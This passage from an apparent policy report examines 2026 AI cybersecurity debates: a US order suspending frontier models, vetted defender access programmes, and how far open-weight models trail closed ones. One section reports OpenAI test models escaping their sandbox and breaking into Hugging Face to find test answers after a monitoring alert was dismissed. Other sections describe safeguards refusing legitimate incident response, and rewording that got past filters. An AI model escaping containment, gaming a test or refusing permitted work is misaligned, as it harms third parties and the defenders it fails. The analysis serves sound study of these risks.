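| Other Glasswing partners using Mythos 5 | No access | No access | Anthropic still negotiating |
| Users of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7 | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

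Defenders lost access within hours and could do nothing about it. Even the Glasswing partners, who had already passed Anthropic's vetting, lost access. Some may have been without it for longer than 18 days, because on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the remaining partners at home and abroad.

Some organisations kept access to Mythos Preview during the shutdown, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. Anthropic did not publish its criteria for access, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this pattern came from the order and how much from the company's own decisions.

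Losing Fable 5 probably mattered little to most people. It had been public for three days, so hardly anyone had built it into their work, and its safeguards already blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, which already received the requests that Fable 5 blocked. The partners who used Mythos 5 lost more, because it had few restrictions and was much more capable at exploitation than the weaker models.

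Attackers probably lost very little. They had no authorised access to Mythos 5, Fable 5 blocked most of what they would want, and the open-weight models remained available. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that week. But if Sacks was right about the jailbreak, the order prevented a large gain for attackers abroad by stopping them from using something close to Mythos.

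In the simple race between attackers and defenders, suppose attackers normally exploit 20% of flaws first, and the suspension slowed defenders by 2% but did not slow attackers at all. The attackers' share would rise to 20.3%, and only while the suspension lasted. The fourth premise, that defenders lose more than attackers, would then be true of this order, but the harm would be very small. If a suspension slowed defenders by 20%, perhaps because they had relied on the model for a year, the share would rise to 23.8%.

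### The missing outcome data

No one appears to have measured how the suspension affected security. Four days into it, Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find flaws and test defensive methods, and that a blunt restriction could "slow patching". Her forecast was reasonable, but she did not identify a patch that came late or a project that stopped. Moussouris wrote in July, also without giving figures, that attackers had carried on with GPT-5.5 and other models.

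An effect of the likely size would be hard to see in one company's records. Suppose a company normally fixes 20 serious flaws in 18 days. Chance alone would move that number up or down by four or five, so nobody would notice if the suspension reduced it by two. Across 50 such companies, the expected total is 1,000 and chance would move it by about 32, so a drop of 100 would stand out. Fixes arrive in batches, so the real variation would be larger, but Anthropic and its partners could probably still detect a 10% drop if they pooled their records.

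Measuring the suspension's effects would require data from after 30 June. If a team needs 5 days to find a flaw and 25 to deploy the fix, a search that the suspension prevented on 12 June would have led to a finished patch on 12 July. Any delay would therefore show up in July and August, after the models had returned. Harm from attacks would take even longer to appear, because victims often discover an intrusion late and many never disclose it.

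A good study would also need a comparison group. The organisations that Commerce approved on 26 June would be a poor one because Commerce chose them for their importance, so they probably differ from the partners that waited longer. Partners that kept Mythos Preview could be a better one if researchers matched them with similar partners that lost access. The market outside Anthropic was also somewhat disrupted, because on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its older models remained on sale.

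If such a study found no effect, it would show only that defenders can cope for 18 days without a model most of them had barely started to use, not that suspensions in general are harmless.

### An emergency order and a statutory process

Anthropic objected to this order, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, said that the government "should have the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had proposed such a power days earlier, for models that a third party had found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. So the episode is evidence about a sudden order with no published standard, but only limited evidence about safety laws in general.

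The concern about favouritism had a concrete basis, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over how the military could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Sacks denied any connection. With a published standard, outsiders could have judged whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 met it. Instead, the models' return depended partly on restored trust. Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) reported a September interview in which Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked".

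Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some export limits on AI may be justified, called on Congress to write clear and consistent rules, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Kessler, however, told the House committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review in the June executive order. The R Street Institute notes that the same order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, which the letter to Anthropic imposed ten days later.

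Commerce could have avoided some of the harm to defenders even without a new law. Its first letter could have included the exemption of 26 June, which covered approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic already knew who its Glasswing partners were, so they might never have lost access to Mythos 5. Commerce could also have asked, before it acted, whether other models produced the same results. Anthropic says it had confirmed by the evening of the shutdown that GPT-5.5 did.

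A statute might not have treated defenders better. A provisional suspension under the July version of the FRONTIER Act could last two and a half times as long as this one. The bill has an exemption for public information, but it does not count other foundation models as sources, so the exemption would not have applied merely because Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws.

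## Incident and threat reports: blocked defenders and unblocked attackers

About two weeks after Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5, the AI platform Hugging Face tried to use it to investigate a break-in, but the model refused much of the work. A Chinese open-weight model did the work instead. Critics of safeguards often cite the case, but it also supports safeguards, because the intruder was a group of OpenAI models running without their usual ones. Other reports from 2026 show that attackers have substitutes for restricted models, though these are several months behind. It is unclear whether attackers have become more successful.

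### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in that AI agents carried out from start to finish. A malicious dataset made the company's servers run the intruder's code. The intruder then stole credentials, such as access keys, and used them to reach several internal systems. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets.

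The company's logs held more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. A single analyst would have needed more than seven working weeks to read them at one minute per entry. Responders wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This required sending the agents large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, but the safeguards on the hosted models blocked those requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

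The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company, which would have been a good reason to do so even without the refusals.

These were false refusals by Anthropic's own standards, because its July policy lists incident response and taking malware apart as benign. They also cast some doubt on whether the low refusal rate in the controlled tests, where Fable 5 refused in only 5 of 93 investigations, would carry over to a real emergency. Those tests used set questions about simulated incidents, whereas Hugging Face was submitting live attack material in bulk.

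Hugging Face does not say how much time it lost to the refusals. Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response. But the intrusion was over by 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the company's alert system had not linked the signs of the attack while it was under way. The refusals therefore probably slowed the investigation more than they prolonged the attack. A slow investigation is still dangerous, because a company that doesn't know which credentials an intruder took can't be sure it has locked the intruder out.

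Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. It said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it sent its complaints to the providers. Few victims would have coped as well, since hosting open-weight models is not part of most victims' business.

### The other half of the case

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models had been taking an internal test of hacking skill in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the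 answers to the test.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that its public models have so that the test would measure the models' full ability. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to breached.company, four accounts of the incident, including one by the unpaid outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research, agree on the forensic facts.

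OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe, which is plausible because the agents were openly attacking another company's systems. But OpenAI is judging its own product, and detection stops an attack only if someone acts on it. Before the attack, on 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI noticed signs of the new activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

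The case offers evidence for both sides. A strong model without safeguards broke into a real company without anyone asking it to, which is a good reason to keep safeguards on publicly available models. The safeguards on other models then obstructed the victim. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by the IT supplier WWT, accepts both points but concludes that blanket refusals do little to stop determined attackers, because this attacker never used a safeguarded commercial service. However, the attacker operated without safeguards only because its own developer had removed them, so the incident is poor evidence about which models criminals use.

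The break-in is better evidence about where a rule could help. A rule on how developers contain their internal tests, such as the wording Representative Subramanyam sought for the FRONTIER Act, would have addressed the cause of the break-in without requiring any hosted model to refuse a responder's request.

### Refusals that security companies report

TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) describes an exercise in which staff at ExtraHop, a threat detection company, asked AI agents to investigate whether anyone was exploiting a known Windows flaw. Many models refused when the request named the flaw and asked about signs of active exploitation. Most completed the same investigation when staff described it as odd network behaviour and set it out step by step, but one major model refused every version.

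ExtraHop's workaround suggests that those safeguards reacted to wording. Matt Suiche, a security veteran, had the same impression of Fable 5 in June. In *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, a TechCrunch article reposted on poweredbyai.app, he complains that its safeguards treated a request for secure code as security work and sent it to a weaker model. Attackers can reword requests too, so a safeguard of this kind makes both sides do some extra work, but defenders may have to do it in the middle of an emergency.

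Some companies are redesigning their products so that a refusal matters less. The Agentic SOC Alliance, which 15 security vendors founded in July, has proposed a design that keeps a security team's data and controls separate from the AI model, so the team can switch models when one refuses. Palo Alto Networks gives another reason for using several models. In its tests, no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little.

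That result suggests that the strongest models don't find everything that weaker ones do, a question Withers had left open. If so, early access is less valuable, and a defender who loses access to one model will miss some discoveries that the others won't make.

Cisco Talos argues that a few months earlier, hosted models were so far ahead in reasoning and coding that it was reasonable to accept their refusals, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. It advises security teams to track how often their models refuse. If many teams did so and published the results, outsiders could estimate far better than they can from anecdotes how much refusals hinder ordinary work.

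All of these companies have a commercial interest in the issue. Cisco and ExtraHop sell security products, and Palo Alto Networks is marketing a defence service that uses several AI models. Such vendors gain if customers decide they need a supplier that can switch between models for them. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and benefits when people think well of them. The reports are still specific enough to be credible. They establish that refusals interrupt real security work, but not how often, because they give no refusal rates.

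### How far open-weight models trail

The third premise in the case against restriction is that attackers have substitutes for what a rule withholds. Their quality depends on the gap between open-weight and closed models on security tasks, which several groups measured in 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI built from security benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US government's testing centre, CAISI, ran its own tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate by the company Lyptus Research.

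| Measured by | Open-weight model | Lag on security tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on long simulated attacks |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June) | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, in Barry | GLM-5.3 (August) | 6 to 7 months |

Saxe's estimate of a few months was therefore about right. The gap had also narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured 6 to 10 months.

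The estimates may differ partly because each group counts the lag differently. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch found that the best open-weight model in October scored about the same as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier, in March or April. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag measured from release to release was only about four months.

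Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic sells a closed model that competes with Z.ai's, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

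Open-weight models can trail closed models by much more on the hardest tasks than they do on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 difficult exploitation tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. Only weeks later, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, though on a different test. A government that used the July result to estimate how long a restriction would hold attackers back could have been badly wrong by September.

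These tests also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI's longest exercise is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody defends the network, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. The tests are a fair way to compare models, but they do not show how often either kind would succeed against a well-defended company.

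### What attackers use

Saxe thought attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because the developer can watch for abuse, but some attackers have used them. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group linked to China had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes a single operator who used two AI platforms to attack nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks, an operation of a size that had previously needed a team.

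Evidence that attackers use open-weight models is thinner. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint had seen hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. Cisco Talos says that after AI companies banned state-sponsored groups, the groups switched to models they ran themselves. The forum discussions don't show that hackers used GLM-5.2 in an attack, but the switch Talos describes is what critics of restriction predict.

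The known cases probably understate the use of open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor downloaded copies. Recovering an attacker's files, as the security firm Gambit did in the Mexican case, can reveal some of this use.

Much of what attackers do with AI doesn't require a strong model. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, lists better phishing messages, copies of real websites and some steps of an attack. Sanabria had seen little evidence by September that attackers were routinely using AI to create zero-day exploits, and suggests that old flaws still work well enough for them. If so, limiting the use of AI to find new flaws would block something most criminals were not yet doing.

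Governments have become more worried. The alliance of intelligence agencies that issued the June warning said AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of threats. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* infers that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities from attackers. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a US contractor that sells cyber services, describes a reported case from mid-August in which suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. It also treats the Hugging Face break-in as proof that the model has become the attacker, although nobody directed that attack.

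The third premise is largely true on this evidence, but the substitutes are four to seven months behind, and some capable attackers preferred a hosted model even though its developer could catch them. A restriction therefore hinders attackers, though probably less than it hinders a defender who has no alternative ready.

### Whether attackers succeed more often

Opponents of open weights expect break-ins to increase as strong models spread, but Saxe saw no surge. The evidence in early October seemed to favour Saxe. Blanco reports that more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has defended open models, had found no serious attack publicly attributed to the model.

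Lambert was less sure by the end of the month. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a sudden run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including PHP2Shell and one in GitLab, a widely used platform for storing code. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance also paused withdrawals, and news reports said hackers might have stolen billions. Lambert gives this little weight because hackers have robbed the crypto industry for years. The Wall Street Journal reported that incident responders were under strain, which Lambert takes as a sign of "the system working".

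The number of disclosed flaws could rise sharply while successful attacks rose, fell or stayed the same. Researchers and software makers disclose most flaws, so the October figures partly reflect defenders using AI to find problems that had been there for years. But each disclosure starts a race to patch the flaw before attackers exploit it, and responders who are already overstretched will lose more of those races.

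The lack of attacks attributed to GLM-5.3 is also weak evidence. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions and still could not tell whether its attacker was a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one, and it turned out to be neither. Most victims have poorer records, and no developer comes forward to identify the model. A better measure would be the number of break-ins at the same organisations before and after August 2026, regardless of which model the attacker used, perhaps taken from insurance claims. But closed models improved over the same months, so a rise would not by itself show that open weights had caused it.

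Saxe's observation was sound when made, and nobody has yet shown that it no longer holds. But the open-weight models that prompted the strongest warnings have been available for only a few months, which may be too short a time for their effects to show.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

AISI treats the lag before attackers get a capability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, so a restriction may be useful even if the lag is only months. Fasano and colleagues say that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

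Suppose a new model gives selected defenders a 120-day lead over attackers. They find a flaw on day 30, and the software's maker releases a patch on day 60. Users then have 60 days to install it before attackers can find the flaw with an open-weight model. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers could also have found the flaw on day 30, and every user would have been exposed until at least day 60.

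Sixty days is not enough time for everyone to patch, given the slow patching in Lohn and Jackson's data. The lead is still useful if it lets a good number of users install patches they would otherwise have installed too late.

Patches can also give attackers a head start. Open-source developers often publish a fix in their code before they ship it to users, and anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could build an attack during this interval, called the patch gap. They gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out, and up to 48 hours per version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

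The computing for each attack cost about $1,000. The full research on Firefox cost more than $100,000. A criminal would not have to repeat most of that spending for each new version, but one starting from nothing would still have to build a working set-up. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, and cost about as much in total as the Firefox research.

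None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 refused the work. The team had described it as a security exercise, but an attacker could have described it the same way. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence.

Their experiment changes what early access can achieve. A programme that gives defenders a strong model will produce many fixes, and each published fix can guide an attacker who has only a weaker model. In the invented example, the fix would lead attackers to the flaw by day 60 or earlier, instead of day 120. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that still leaves attackers more time than GLM-5.3 needed.

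### What limits on open weights would do to responders

Governments worry about the same features of open-weight models that helped Hugging Face. AISI notes that users can run these models privately and that providers cannot change or withdraw them. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards, which simple techniques bypassed between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also benefit defenders.

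The dispute over open weights became public in July. In *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes a letter that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology with a few providers. Nvidia has an interest in the spread of open-weight models because it sells the chips they run on. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called instead for action against industrial-scale distillation.

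A ban on publishing new weights would leave existing copies with both attackers and defenders. Responders who obeyed the law would have to keep using ageing models, while attackers could download new ones from any country that still allowed publication. If every country with a capable developer joined the ban, attackers would lose access to new open-weight models too, and these models would fall further behind closed ones. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so an American law alone could not cut off that access.

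A narrower rule might ban American organisations from using Chinese models. It would barely affect attackers, but it would have stopped an American responder from doing what Hugging Face did. How much responders would lose depends on how good the best permitted replacement is. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier in general ability, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Losing the Chinese models would therefore set responders back by about 12 weeks.

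That lag is probably acceptable for log analysis. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the Hugging Face investigation, and CAISI rated its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Counting back 177 days from 3 December puts Ergo level with the closed models of early June 2026. Ergo is therefore very likely more capable than GLM-5.2, although the two comparisons use different benchmarks. Responders would still need to check whether Ergo refuses forensic work, and to install and test it before an incident. A ban that took effect immediately, as the June order did, would leave them no time for this.

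## Results from access programmes for vetted defenders

A developer can withhold a model from the public and still give it to vetted defenders. If that works, restricting models need not weaken cyber defence. Anthropic and OpenAI both ran access programmes of this kind in 2026. Participants found vulnerabilities much faster than software maintainers could fix them, and large organisations got earlier and better access than volunteers and small firms.

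### Who can join, and on what terms

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with about 50 organisations whose software much of the internet depends on. It gave them Claude Mythos Preview, a model the public could not use. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted these organisations to find the flaws in their software first. On 2 June it added about 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new members.

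Anyone with a paid account can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. It started in April with one level of access, which did not include Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), updated on 6 October, describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of the Daybreak product suite and has two tiers, Blue and Red.

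| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens up | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, but running late |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | None |
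| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | Not given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security assessments, vulnerability research | Not given |

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organisations for their registration details. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key.

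Anthropic asks for more evidence before it allows offensive work. A penetration-testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent credit for a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for a year, employ at least two certified testers and produce a client reference, contract or test report from the past 12 months. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These checks provide some evidence of who is asking and with what permission, which a request alone cannot. They don't verify each test, so an approved tester could still target systems outside the agreed scope.

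The data terms matter because security work involves secrets. Anthropic requires participants to let it store their data to watch for misuse. Its original application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations that had arranged for the company to keep none of their data. Organisations with a data-retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can now keep it for internal work. OpenAI customers have to request such an arrangement separately from approval. A responder whose logs are full of stolen credentials, as Hugging Face's were, might reasonably prefer to run a model on its own machines even after passing every check.

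### What Mozilla and other partners found

The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which shipped 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes 271 of them, all in Firefox 150, to Claude Mythos Preview, along with roughly 37 more in other releases. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger the flaw. One of the flaws it described was 20 years old.

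A flaw can be rated high even if protections such as the sandbox would stop an attacker from taking over the browser with that flaw alone. Mozilla also rates flaws by how the program crashes, generally without building an exploit to check. Some of the 271 might therefore never have been useful to an attacker, but fixing them all probably took less work than finding out which.

It is harder to say how much of this depended on a restricted model. Mozilla had first found serious flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model. It had also built a harness, software that directs the model, runs the tests the model writes and discards findings that cannot be reproduced. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) notes that Mozilla found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6 as it found in a later version with Mythos. But Mozilla's methods improved between the two versions, so the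 stronger model does not explain the whole increase. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla, which tried several models on Firefox, reports that each upgrade was better at finding flaws, writing test cases to prove them and explaining them. Running both models through the finished harness on the same files would show how much difference the model made.

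Cloudflare, another Anthropic partner, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical in severity. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of that severity, but Anthropic did not say how many had been fixed. Palo Alto Networks shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release, so at least some partners were keeping up.

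Mosk's study is still the best evidence on attacks. It found that attackers exploited a smaller share of the disclosed flaws, but the number they exploited did not fall. Even a large count of flaws found cannot show that the partners suffered fewer break-ins.

### From found to fixed

Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports the flaws it finds to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Its public dashboard tracks these flaws from discovery to patch. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

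| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that had received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and maintainers released about 3 patches a day. The gap isn't only due to recent reports that maintainers haven't had time to patch. Every report sent by 22 May had passed Anthropic's usual 90-day deadline by late August, and even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, only 39% of them would have been patched.

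The real backlog of unpatched flaws is probably smaller than 4,458. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the patch. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request, and some of those reports may be false alarms.

Human review is slow, as patching is, and Anthropic calls it "the rate limiting step". By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers through this review process. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some had asked it to report more slowly.

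An outside check in September raised doubts about the quality of the reports. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity also recounts that five flaws reported in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, turned out to be one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check these comparisons against the public ledger.

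The contrast with Mozilla suggests that staff matter at least as much as the model. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes their speed largely to being able to fix their code without going through volunteers. Volunteers with dozens of reported flaws still to patch are in the position Faghani simulated, where losing a model that only finds flaws does little harm. Losing help with patches would do much more harm, but neither company requires verification for ordinary patching.

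A patch protects users only after they install it, and Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws does not show how widely people have installed the fixes. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update late. That precaution may now protect them for less time, because Ament and colleagues' work on Firefox showed that an attacker with an open-weight model can exploit a flaw using the published code of its fix.

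### Who is left out

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when its Glasswing programme had about 200 members. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported in September that thousands of people at 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces used Daybreak. If 200,000 organisations needed access, 2,000 would be 1% of them, although one software maker can protect many others. OpenAI did not say how many applicants it had turned down, and Anthropic's programme page gives no admission figures.

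**Independent researchers** can join both programmes, but only at the lower tier. In Anthropic's, they can confirm that a flaw is real but cannot get the tier for writing exploits. Theori would probably qualify for that tier because it is a company with a credited discovery, but a researcher who did the same work alone would not. In OpenAI's, individuals can get Blue but cannot apply for Red. Blue members get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for anyone without Red.

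Approval can be quick, but the process can also fail. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a researcher whom Anthropic had approved at once reports that OpenAI turned them down even though they passed its identity check. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes another user who lost access when a paid plan lapsed and could not regain it after renewing. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override such decisions. It has also admitted removing some individuals' access because of its own technical error, and told them to apply again. People whose applications go smoothly rarely post about it, so we cannot estimate from these complaints how often the process fails.

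The access rules make client work harder for small firms. Anthropic's approval covers a firm's own systems, and work for customers needs a separate application for each service. OpenAI likewise limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal use and directs companies that serve others to a partner programme. A hospital that relies on outside testers therefore depends on the testing firm getting approval. A firm with one certified tester and no accreditation would not meet Anthropic's listed requirements for offensive work.

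**Volunteer maintainers** have gained the most since the spring. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes advanced security tools as having been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and presents Glasswing as a way to change that. Any maintainer can now apply for Defense Access to use a Mythos model, though those on the cheapest paid plan must buy extra credits. Anthropic also supports a project that helps maintainers sort through bug reports. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that OpenAI runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to find and fix flaws in open-source software. Most maintainers would probably benefit more from help with fixes than from another source of bug reports.

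For defenders outside the United States, access depends on where they live and which identity documents they have. Glasswing's expansion reached more than 15 countries, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a report that these countries were friendly to the United States. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC* describes an applicant whose Korean identity card repeatedly failed verification and who was then blocked from trying again, even with a passport.

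Some defenders choose not to use the access programmes. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards stopped it from making the change. The engineer objected to the identity check, the data terms and the wait. Anthropic's target for this tier was two days, which is long for a one-line fix. The engineer instead used GLM-5.3 on a European host to prove the flaw, fix it and test the fix. The post describes a false refusal of the kind of work that Anthropic says needs no special access, and shows that GLM-5.3 was good enough for this job.

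Approval doesn't end refusals either. On an earlier version of its programme page, Anthropic said it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. In an approval letter sent on 2 September, Anthropic (2026) offered a form for reporting wrongful blocks. OpenAI gives similar warnings. Neither company has published a refusal rate for approved users, though both could calculate one from their records.

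### Protecting people who never get access

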